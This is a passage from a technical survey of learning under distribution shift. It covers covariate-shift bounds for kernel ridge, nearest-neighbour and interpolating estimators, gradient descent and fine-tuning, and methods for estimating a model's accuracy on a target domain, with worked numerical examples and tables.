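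A developer who knows the norm of the true function might instead minimise the source error over all functions with at most that norm. Without a shift, this works as well as a penalty, but under covariate shift it can do much worse. Suppose there are two features with true coefficients 0 and 1, and noise makes the unconstrained fit 0.9 and 1. Both features have mean square 1 on the target, but the second has only 0.01 on the source. The constrained fit is then about $(0.89,\,0.46)$, the vector of length at most 1 whose source predictions are closest to those of the unconstrained fit. The constraint lowers the source error from 0.81 to 0.79 but raises the target error from 0.81 to 1.09.

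Ma and colleagues construct cases with $a=2$ in which the constrained method's worst-case risk is at least of order $B^3/n^2$, compared with $(B/n)^{2/3}$ for kernel ridge. If $B$ grows as $n^{2/3}$, the constrained method does not improve as $n$ grows, while the risk of kernel ridge falls as $n^{-2/9}$. The construction shows a gap between the methods only for large shifts, because $B^3/n^2$ is larger than $(B/n)^{2/3}$ only when $B$ exceeds $n^{4/7}$. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the density ratio would have to be between about 2,700 and 10,000.

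### Capped weights for unbounded ratios

Many mild shifts have no finite $B$. If the source is a Gaussian with variance 0.9 and the target has the same mean and variance 1, the density ratio $w$ grows without limit in the tails, although $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ is only 1.006. For such cases, Ma and colleagues multiply each squared error by the density ratio, capped at $\sqrt{nV^2}$, where $V^2$ is an upper limit on $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$. The cap affects at most a share $\sqrt{V^2/n}$ of the target, by Markov's inequality, because the average of $w$ over the target equals $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$.

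The resulting rate replaces $B$ with $V^2$ and $\log n$ with $\log^3n$. It is again the best possible apart from logarithms, now over all pairs of distributions within the limit $V^2$. The proof also requires bounded features $\phi_j$.

Capped weights might also help when the ratio is bounded, since $V^2$ can be much smaller than $B$. Suppose one region contains 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, and the ratio is constant elsewhere. Then $B=100$ but $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ is only 10.8, which lowers the rate by a factor of 4.4 for $a=2$. But with 10,000 examples, the extra logarithms raise it by a factor of 19, so the theory does not determine which method to use at this sample size. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* extends the analysis of both kinds of shift to other losses, including those for classification and quantile prediction.

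### Source examples near each target input

Density ratios compare source and target at the same input, but a smooth function can also be learned from nearby inputs. Suppose the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the source has density $2x$ on the same interval. The density ratio is $1/(2x)$, which is unbounded near zero, and $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ is infinite, so neither guarantee above applies. But if the function is smooth, a source example at 0.05 still helps predict the label at 0.01.

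Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, measure the shift by how much source probability lies close to each target input:

$$\rho_h=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\!\left[\frac1{P_S(\text{inputs within distance }h\text{ of }x)}\right].$$

A simple estimator predicts the label at $x$ by averaging the labels of all training examples within distance $h$. On average there are $n$ times $P_S(\cdot)$ of them, and the variance of the prediction is roughly $\sigma^2$ divided by that number. If the expected label changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the bias is at most $Lh$. Averaging over the target gives an excess risk of at most a constant times

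$$L^2h^2+\frac{\sigma^2+M^2}n\,\rho_h,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the true function. The $M^2$ covers target inputs with no source example nearby.

In the example with density $2x$, $\rho_h$ is 10.9 at $h=0.1$, compared with 5.4 for a uniform source. At $h=0.01$ it is 165, compared with 50. The shift therefore raises the variance to roughly two to three times its uniform-source value at these distances, although judging by the density ratio alone, the increase could be unlimited.

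How fast $\rho_h$ grows as $h$ shrinks determines the rate. If $\rho_h$ grows as $h^{-\alpha}$, the best choice of $h$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-2/(2+\alpha)}$, and for $\alpha\ge1$ no method can do better on the hardest pairs of distributions with that $\alpha$. A uniform source on an interval has $\alpha=1$ and a rate of $n^{-2/3}$. A source with density $2x$ has the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, and one with density $3x^2$ has $\alpha=2$ and a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

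An earlier measure, the transfer exponent, depends on the target input where source data are sparsest. For density $2x$, it predicts a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. With a million examples, ignoring constants, this gives an error of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Averaging over the target avoids this overestimate because few target inputs lie close to zero. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) applies the averaged measure to sequential training data, where each input may depend on the one before.

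Pathak and colleagues also allow labelled target examples. In one dimension with $\alpha\ge1$, $n_S$ source examples help about as much as $n_S^{3/(2+\alpha)}$ target examples. With $\alpha=2$, a million source examples are equivalent to about 32,000 target examples, and a hundred million are equivalent to about a million. As the source sample grows between these sizes, the number of equivalent target examples per source example falls from 3.2% to 1%. If the density ratio were bounded by $B$, this fraction would stay at $1/B$.

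### Samples that cover different parts of the target

The hardest pairs in these families are very irregular, and rates designed for them can hide the benefit of having both kinds of data. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov (2026) considers only smoother densities and finds that the two samples together can give a faster rate than either alone.

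Consider an estimator that chooses a suitable number of neighbours separately at each input. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples in $d$ dimensions, its squared error at $x$ is roughly

$$\big(n_S\,p_S(x)+n_T\,p_T(x)\big)^{-r},\qquad r=\frac2{2+d},$$

when the true function has bounded slope. Averaging this over the target brings in two more exponents. Let $g_S$ be the largest exponent for which $\mathbb E_T[p_S(x)^{-g}]$ is finite for every $g$ below it, and define $g_T$ in the same way with $p_T$ in place of $p_S$.

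- **$r$** describes how hard the function is to learn where data are plentiful. It falls as the number of dimensions rises.
- **$g_S$** describes how much of the target lies where source inputs are scarce. A low value means a large share.
- **$g_T$** describes how much of the target lies in its own sparse tails, where even target samples contain few examples.

With source data alone, the error shrinks at the rate $n_S^{-\min(g_S,r)}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $g_S$ exceeds $r$, the shift does not worsen this rate, though it may still increase the constant. Otherwise, the error comes mainly from regions where source data are rare. With target data alone, the rate is $n_T^{-\min(g_T,r)}$.

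The rate can improve on both of these when $r$ lies between $g_S$ and $g_T$. Suppose both distributions are exponential, with mean 1 for the source and mean 2 for the target. Then $g_S=1/2$, $g_T=1$ and $r=2/3$. The rate is $n_S^{-1/2}$ with source data alone and $n_T^{-2/3}$ with target data alone. With both, it is $(n_Sn_T)^{-1/3}$ when $n_T$ lies between $\sqrt{n_S}$ and $n_S$. The source sample covers small inputs well, and the target sample covers the large inputs that the source seldom produces.

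With a million source and 10,000 target examples, these rates are 0.0010, 0.0022 and 0.0005. They leave out constant factors, which matter here. Averaging the local error formula over the target, with errors capped at 1, gives 0.0037, 0.0099 and 0.0024. Combining the samples therefore reduces the error by about a third, rather than by half, as computed from the rates.

Training on source data can also give a lower target error than training on the same amount of target data. Suppose the target has density $(1+x)^{-2}$ for $x\ge0$, and the source has the heavier-tailed density $\frac14(1+x)^{-1.25}$. The same averaging gives an error of 0.0013 with a million source examples and 0.0037 with a million target examples. Much of the target error comes from large inputs, which are more common in the source.

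Zamolodtchikov's estimator can be used without knowing $g_S$ or $g_T$, but it requires knowing how smooth the true function is. The theory also requires each density to vary by at most a fixed factor over any distance of 1. Exponential distributions satisfy this condition, but Gaussians and the density $2x$ from the earlier example do not.

### Fitting noisy data exactly

The other kind of flexibility comes from the number of parameters. With more coefficients than examples, infinitely many linear models fit the training labels exactly, including their noise. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the shortest coefficient vector, and it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. It can still predict well, which is called benign overfitting, if the inputs have high variance in a few directions (the head) and low variance in a very large number of others (the tail).

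In a long tail, the tail components of any two examples are almost orthogonal. The model can therefore fit the noise in each label by adding a small multiple of that example's tail component to the coefficients. A new input has almost no overlap with any of these components, so the fitted noise barely changes its prediction. The tail also shrinks the head coefficients as a ridge penalty would, with $\nu$ equal to the sum of the tail variances divided by $n$.

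Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, work out what happens on a shifted target when source and target share eigenvectors. Let the head have $k$ directions, and let $R$ be the effective number of tail directions, which equals the actual number if their variances are equal. Suppose the shift multiplies all head variances by $u$ and all tail variances by $v$. Per unit of noise variance, the excess risk due to noise is then, up to constants,

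$$u\,\frac kn+v\,\frac nR.$$

The first term is the error least squares would have with only the $k$ head directions. The second is the error from noise that enters through the tail directions. The table shows the formula's values for 60 examples, 10 head directions and tail directions of equal variance.

| Coefficients | No shift | Head ×2, tail ×0.1 | Head ×0.5, tail ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
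| 334 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 6,010 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Each shift changes from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, as the number of coefficients grows. With 130 coefficients, most of the error comes through the tail, so the target's tail variance determines whether a shift helps or harms. With 6,010, the tail hardly matters, and the model behaves like ordinary least squares on the head. Mallinar and colleagues simulated the shift in the third column with these values of $n$ and $k$ and saw the same reversal.

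They also summarise an earlier analysis, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), in which the numbers of examples and dimensions grow at the same rate. In that setting, a shift increases the error if it raises the total variance of the inputs and reduces the error if it lowers the total variance. The first row of the table shows that total variance does not always predict the effect of a shift. In the simulation, each tail variance was a millionth of a head variance, so doubling the head variances almost doubled the total, yet the formula gives a lower error.

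Adding tail directions protects against a higher tail variance on the target, because $v$ is divided by $R$, but it doesn't protect against a higher variance in the head. It also cannot recover signal in the tail, because the interpolator learns almost nothing about the tail coefficients. If the true tail coefficients are $\beta_i^*$ and the target variances are $t_i$, the excess risk includes roughly $\sum_{i>k}t_i(\beta_i^*)^2$. Bias was negligible in Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, but it would be large on a target that amplifies tail directions with real signal.

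Tests on photographs agreed with the theory for linear models. Mallinar and colleagues fitted interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and tested them on altered copies. Blur lowers the variance of the images, and it raised accuracy above that on the original test images. Random noise adds variance in the tail, and it lowered accuracy. When they applied both, accuracy rose with a long effective tail and fell with a short one. (The paper's text assigns 2,000 training images to the long-tail case and 500 to the other. By its own definition, these labels appear to be swapped.)

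Neural networks behaved like the linear interpolator only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, regardless of the network's width. The full image collection has far more examples than each image has pixels, and networks trained on it did worse on both blurred and noisy images than on the originals. So having more parameters than examples is not enough for these results to apply.

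### When the best ridge penalty is negative

Because the tail already acts as a penalty, the total shrinkage on the head can be more than is best for the target. When this happens, a negative ridge penalty improves the predictions by cancelling some of the shrinkage.

Suppose all head directions have variance 1 in the source, and the tail adds an implicit penalty $\tau$. With an explicit penalty $\nu$, ridge keeps a share $1/(1+\tau+\nu)$ of each head coefficient, provided that $n$ is much larger than $k$. Let $t_i$ be the target variance in direction $i$. Minimising the sum of squared bias and variance over $\nu$ gives

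$$\nu=\frac{\sigma^2}n\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\le k}t_i}{\sum_{i\le k}t_i(\beta_i^*)^2}-\tau.$$

The best explicit penalty is negative whenever the implicit penalty is larger than the fraction term, which falls as more of the target's variance lies in directions with strong signal. For example, suppose only the first of ten head directions has a nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, with $\sigma^2/n=0.02$ and $\tau=0.1$. If the target equals the source, the best explicit penalty is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. If the target has variance 10 in the first direction and 1 in the others, it is $0.038-0.1=-0.062$. The excess risk on that second target is 0.54 with a penalty of 0.1, 0.40 with no explicit penalty and 0.37 with a penalty of $-0.062$.

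Most of the gain here comes from dropping the positive penalty. A negative penalty is also risky because it magnifies the noise that leaks through the tail, about sevenfold in this example. The calculation therefore holds only if the tail is long enough to make that noise negligible. The estimator becomes unstable when the penalty is close to $-\tau$.

Under model shift, the best ridge penalty can be negative even with a single coefficient and plenty of data. If the coefficient is 1 in the source and 1.2 in the target, with $\sigma^2/n=0.02$ and source variance 1, the best multiple of the least-squares estimate is 1.18, which corresponds to a ridge penalty of $-0.15$. Finding this value requires labelled target data, because the source data don't show which way the coefficient has moved.

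### Stochastic gradient descent

Developers train most large models by stochastic gradient descent, which also shrinks some directions more than others, even though it has no explicit penalty. In a direction with source variance $s_i$, each step of size $\delta$ removes on average a share $\delta s_i$ of the remaining error, so after $K$ steps about $(1-\delta s_i)^K$ of the initial error is left. With $s_i=1/i^2$, $\delta=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, training removes almost all of the error in direction 10, about two thirds in direction 30 and about a tenth in direction 100.

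Liu and colleagues compare this shrinkage with that of the minimax linear estimator. Both roughly multiply the least-squares coefficients by a matrix, which the paper calls a preconditioner. The best matrix depends on the target, but gradient descent's matrix depends only on the source.

Their version of the algorithm splits the $n$ examples into $\log_2n$ phases and divides the step sizes by four after each one. With 65,536 examples, there are 16 phases of 4,096 steps. The early phases cover most of the distance and the late ones average out noise. The algorithm keeps two coefficient vectors, $w$ and $z$, and updates them after each example:

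$$\begin{aligned}q&=\theta w+(1-\theta)z, & g&=(x^\top q-y)\,x,\\ w&\leftarrow q-\delta g, & z&\leftarrow\omega q+(1-\omega)z-\delta' g.\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\omega$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The vector $z$ carries information from earlier gradients. This technique, called momentum, speeds up learning in low-variance directions. If $\delta'=\delta$ and both vectors start at the same point, they stay equal and the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

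The condition for optimality involves three exponents, $a$, $s$ and $c$. The source variances fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$. The true coefficients satisfy $\sum_i i^{-a(1-s)}(\beta_i^*)^2\le1$, so $s=1$ limits the length of the coefficient vector, and a smaller $s$ allows larger coefficients in low-variance directions. The target variances fall at least as fast as $i^{-a(1+c)}$. A bounded density ratio corresponds to $c=0$, and a negative $c$ allows the target to have relatively more variance in directions that vary little in the source.

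If $s\ge1-1/a$, ordinary gradient descent has the best possible worst-case rate over all such targets, up to logarithmic factors, for any $c$ above both $1/a-2$ and $-s$. Momentum extends this to $s>(a-1)^2/(a(2a-1))$. For $a=2$, the thresholds on $s$ are 1/2 and 1/6. With $a=2$ and $s=1$, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$ for $c=0$, the same as for kernel ridge regression, and $n^{-1/3}$ for $c=-1/2$. With a million examples, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The result assumes well-chosen step sizes, and source accuracy may be a poor guide to choosing them for the target.

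Liu and colleagues also suggest an explanation for abilities that appear suddenly as training data grow. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the first 100 directions and $a=2$. Gradient descent learns about $n^{1/3}$ directions from $n$ examples, so the worst-case risk stays flat until $n$ reaches about a million and then falls. It stays flat because, in the worst case, the whole signal lies in the last direction to be learned. If the signal were spread evenly over the 100 directions, the improvement would be gradual, and 125,000 examples would already remove half of the error due to bias.

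### Pretraining on the source, fine-tuning on the target

The same calculation shows what a small labelled target sample can add. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.001 in the source, and 0.1 and 1 in the target. Both coefficients equal 1 in both domains, training starts from zero with a step size of 0.1, and the labels have no noise. The table shows the share of each coefficient left to learn after 10,000 source examples, 100 target examples, or both in that order.

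| Training | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Excess risk on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0% | 37% | 0.135 |
| Target only | 37% | 0% | 0.013 |
| Source, then target | 0% | 0% | below 0.001 |

Fine-tuning corrects the coefficients for the directions that vary most in the target data and leaves the others close to their pretrained values. Training on the target alone would need about 1,000 examples to learn the first coefficient equally well. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of target labels needed for directions that vary widely in the source data but only moderately in the target data.

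Under model shift, the pretrained values are wrong, and fine-tuning corrects them at the same unequal speeds. If the first coefficient differed between source and target, 37% of the difference would remain after fine-tuning on 100 target examples. More fine-tuning would remove the rest, but with noisy labels it helps only up to a point, because each additional direction the model fits to a small target sample adds variance.

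### What each guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that the expected label at a given input is the same in source and target, though Mallinar and colleagues also allow model shift, which adds a separate term to the error. The other assumptions differ a great deal.

| Method | True relationship | Source and target inputs | What the developer must know or tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | Has a finite norm under the kernel | Density ratio at most $B$ | $B$, to set the penalty |
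| Kernel ridge with capped weights | The same, with bounded features | $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ at most $V^2$ | The density ratio at every source example, and $V^2$ |
| Averaging within a fixed distance | Changes gradually with the input | $\rho_h$ grows slowly as $h$ shrinks | A suitable distance $h$ |
| Locally chosen neighbours | Changes gradually with the input | Densities roughly constant over short distances | How smooth the function is |
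| Minimum-norm interpolation | Linear, with little signal in the tail | Shared eigenvectors and a long source tail | Nothing |
| Gradient descent | Linear, with coefficients in a given ellipsoid | Source variances fall as a power, and the target does not stress the later directions too much | Step sizes and momentum |

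## What do these guarantees tell someone who deploys a model?

Suppose a hospital wants to use a scan classifier built elsewhere. The developer has the labelled training data and several thousand of the hospital's scans, which no doctor has read. The bounds in the earlier sections depend on quantities that the developer may not be able to estimate from this data.

| Quantity | What the developer can learn without target labels |
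|---|---|
| Second moments of the target inputs, $\Sigma_T$ | A good estimate, given many more inputs than features |
| Density ratio | An estimate, unreliable where source and target barely overlap |
| Consistency error of the trained classifier | A lower limit, from a sample of altered copies |
| Consistency error of the true labelling | Only what an expert can judge by looking at altered copies |
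| Teacher's margin $\gamma$ | The average over the source, but not the margin in each hidden subgroup |
| Expansion factor $c$ | Average connections between known groups, but not the weakest ones |
| Norm bound $b$ | A rough idea, from the source coefficients |
| Model-shift bound $\eta$, or whether $p(y\mid x)$ has changed at all | Nothing |

To estimate the consistency error, the developer can alter each of 1,000 target scans ten times and count the scans whose predicted label changes. If no labels change, the proportion of target scans whose label would change under this test is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, though the true consistency error may be higher.

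The margin condition is harder to check. A classifier that is right on 90% of source scans may be right on 92% of most scans but only 20% of a subgroup that makes up 3% of them. That subgroup violates the label-propagation theorem's margin condition, but the average accuracy does not reveal this. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for such subgroups by perturbing the training inputs of a finished network. The network's predictions change far more often on examples that contradict a shortcut, because it fitted those examples individually instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. The method can find a subgroup only if the source data includes some examples of it.

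### Checking a network with a linear last layer

Many developers keep a pretrained network fixed and fit only a linear last layer to its features. The theory of linear regression then applies, with the features as inputs, and the developer can check how well the source data cover the target:

1. Compute the features of the source examples and the unlabelled target inputs, and from them the matrices $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$.
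2. Solve $\Sigma_Tu=\rho\,\hat\Sigma_Su$. Each solution is a direction $u$ and a ratio $\rho$, the mean square of the features along $u$ on the target divided by that on the source.
3. Add up the ratios and multiply by $\sigma^2/n$. This is the excess risk of least squares, $\frac{\sigma^2}n\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T\hat\Sigma_S^{-1})$, where the source residuals provide an estimate of $\sigma^2$.

Suppose there are 50 features, 5,000 source examples and noise of variance 0.25. Forty directions have a ratio of 1, eight have a ratio of 3 and two have a ratio of 100. The ratios add up to 264, so the excess risk is 0.0132, compared with 0.0025 without a shift. The two directions with a ratio of 100 account for about three quarters of the excess risk under the shift. Labelling 50 typical target inputs would double the information about those two directions and reduce the excess risk to about 0.0081.

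A low result is reassuring only if the coefficients are the same in both domains. If they differ by 0.3 along one direction, and the target features have mean square 1 in that direction, the risk rises by 0.09, about seven times the excess risk in the example. The check cannot detect this difference because it depends only on the features. If the label is not linear in the features, the best linear coefficients can differ between domains even when $p(y\mid x)$ is the same.

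For a logistic last layer, the Fisher information matrices of Ge and colleagues replace $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$. The developer can estimate the Fisher matrices from the inputs and the fitted model, again without target labels.

### Predicting target accuracy from source accuracy

A developer might instead hope that the model with the best source accuracy also does best on the target. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large image networks. It converted each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the models' source and target accuracies often lay close to a straight line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, measures how well the line fits.

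| Source and target | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and the worst region in later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps and new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps and new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

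In the tests that varied them, longer training, different settings and more source data moved models along the line but not off it.

A simple model explains why a line can appear. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs of each class be Gaussian with mean $ym$ and standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top m/(s\lVert\theta\rVert))$. On the target, let the mean be $y(am+h\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation $ks$. Substituting these values gives

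$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=\frac ak\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+\frac{h\,\theta^\top\Delta}{ks\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies near a line with slope $a/k$. With a slope of 0.7, 90% accuracy on the source corresponds to 82% on the target, and 95% corresponds to 88%.

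The linear relationship no longer holds if the shift changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the target adds noise of variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. The denominator $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$ becomes $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+\tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$, so two classifiers with the same source accuracy can lose different amounts. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where $R^2$ was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

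On tumour slides from a new hospital, source and target accuracy did not follow a precise line. Models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the target. The line can even slope downwards, which *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes for coloured digits and satellite images when the training labels are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features. Among models that fitted the noisy satellite labels exactly, those with higher source accuracy did worse on the target. Stopping training early restored the usual upward trend.

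Finding the line's slope and intercept also requires testing at least a few models on labelled target data. Without those labels, a developer can use the line only to choose between models, and must assume that it slopes upwards.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's target accuracy from its confidence. The method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs below the same threshold. For example, if the model is wrong on 8% of the source examples, the threshold is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 20% of target inputs fall below that threshold, the estimated target error is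 20%.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. One comparison method estimates accuracy from the model's average confidence, and the other from how often two separately trained models disagree. All three methods use temperature scaling.

| Target | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
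| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| ENTITY-30, same subgroups | 14.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| ENTITY-30, new subgroups | 26.3 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| LIVING-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| NON-LIVING-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Errors are largest for new subgroups, where Su and colleagues found networks overconfident. The estimates there are therefore probably too optimistic.

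Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple case, where a linear classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut, and the shift changes only how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut is misleading on every input the classifier gets wrong and on every input below the threshold. If such misleading inputs become twice as common, the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold both double, so the estimate stays correct. If the reliable feature instead becomes weaker on the target, the estimate can be too optimistic.

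No method can work for every shift. Suppose that 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones cough, half of the source patients are sick, and a classifier calls everyone who coughs sick. The classifier is wrong on 20% of source patients. The share of patients who cough is 60% in the source and 84% in the target.

- **Under label shift**, 90% of the target patients must be sick, since $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84$. The classifier misses a tenth of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, so its error is 12%.
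- **Under covariate shift**, a quarter of those who cough are healthy and an eighth of those who don't are sick, as in the source. The error is $0.84\times0.25+0.16\times0.125=23\%$.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the source distribution and the target inputs determine $p_T(y\mid x)$ uniquely. Estimating accuracy therefore needs assumptions as strong as those needed to find the best classifier.

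A few hundred labeled target examples can replace these assumptions. If a model classifies 85% of 400 randomly chosen target examples correctly, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 1.8 points, far below the errors for new subgroups in the table. But a subgroup that makes up 2% of the target would contribute only about eight of those examples, so the standard error of its estimated accuracy would be about 13 points.

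### Why fine-tuning a whole network can reduce target accuracy

A developer can fine-tune the whole network instead of fitting only the last layer. This usually raises source accuracy, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it often lowers target accuracy.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the label is $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained network has one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the last layer multiplies it by $v$, which starts at zero. In the source data, $x_2$ is always zero. Fitting only the last layer gives $v=1$, which predicts the correct label for every input.

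Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but $b_2$ never changes because no source example depends on it. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The network then predicts $x_1+0.79x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. Source validation cannot reveal this error because the network is still perfect on the source. Kumar and colleagues call this problem feature distortion.

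In a two-layer linear network with perfect pretrained features, training only the last layer provably gives no target error, while fine-tuning the whole network from a random last layer leaves a positive target error throughout training. Stopping early therefore cannot reduce that error to zero.

Starting from a better last layer can help. In the example, if the developer fits the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model, fine-tuning starts at $v=1$ with no source error, so it changes nothing. The table compares the three methods, with figures in per cent. The averages cover six source datasets and ten targets, and the other columns show target accuracy.

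| | Source average | Target average | LIVING-17 | ENTITY-30 | DomainNet | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 | 77.8 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.2 | 63.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 62.3 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fitting only the last layer did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble their sources. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and last-layer fitting 67.1%. On LIVING-17, fine-tuning also changed the features of source images slightly more than those of target images, as the theory predicts. The advantage of last-layer fitting depends on good pretrained features. With an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better on the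 target.

The covariance check on a fixed network no longer applies after fine-tuning. In the example, the check would cover the single feature $x_1+x_2$, which varies in the source. Once fine-tuning has changed the feature, its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are no longer in the right proportion, so no last layer can make both weights correct.

Large models that combine images and text can also lose accuracy on ordinary images after fine-tuning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data in which between 0% and 100% of the images contained a misleading spurious correlation. The models were then tested on types of correlation absent from fine-tuning. As the share of misleading images rose, both models became more accurate on the new misleading images but less accurate on ordinary ones. The fine-tuning data violated the assumption that cues relate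 to answers as they do in ordinary use.

### When a strong model learns from a weaker one

The labels for fine-tuning may come from a model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong pretrained model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker model (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues explain this by expansion. If the inputs that the teacher mislabels have many neighbours that it labels correctly, a student that tends to give neighbours the same label cannot copy the mistakes without also getting those neighbours wrong.

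A simplified version with two classes makes the condition explicit. Let the teacher be wrong on a share $p$ of the inputs in one class. The student is wrong on a share $e_1$ of those inputs and a share $e_0$ of the others, so it disagrees with the teacher on a share

$$D=p(1-e_1)+(1-p)e_0.$$

Suppose expansion ensures that $e_0\ge c\,e_1$. Then $D\ge p+e_1\big((1-p)c-p\big)$, so copying mistakes increases disagreement when $(1-p)c>p$. With $p=20\%$ and $c=0.5$, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 22% of inputs has copied at most 10% of the teacher's mistakes, and its own error is at most 6%.

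Under distribution shift, the teacher may be wrong much more often. If $p$ rises to 40% and $e_0=0.5e_1$, disagreement is $40\%-0.1e_1$, which is lowest when the student copies every mistake. The student is then also wrong on half of the inputs that the teacher labelled correctly, so its total error is 70%, compared with the teacher's 40%. With $c=0.5$, copying mistakes lowers disagreement once the teacher is wrong on more than a third of the class.

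A developer can use Lang and colleagues' method to estimate expansion on labelled source data, but the estimate may not hold on the target, where $p$ and $c$ may differ. Label propagation avoids part of the problem by using the teacher's labels only on the source.

### Average scores that hide weak subgroups

The line relating source accuracy to target accuracy is an average over all target examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for target examples on which the relation reverses. Their algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation, across many models, between accuracy on the selected examples and source accuracy. They test the selection on models that the search did not use.

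In one test, 1,800 models were trained to detect whether a chest X-ray showed a medical finding. The training (source) images came from four collections and the target images from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on all target images but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area.

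A new model can raise overall accuracy while being less accurate on most of the images. If accuracy falls by one point on 77% of the images and rises by ten points on the rest, overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

The search is designed to find a reversal, so finding one is weaker evidence than it would be in a group chosen in advance. However, random selections kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the reversal doesn't come only from picking hard or mislabelled images. The reversed group was up to half of the target for toxic comments, but only 6% for PACS, a collection of images of objects in different artistic styles.

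The X-ray case probably violates the assumption that the relationship between the label and the features the models use stays the same. A feature that helps in the four source collections seems to lead to wrong predictions for these patients. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show a positive line only because they lack harmful shifts of this kind.

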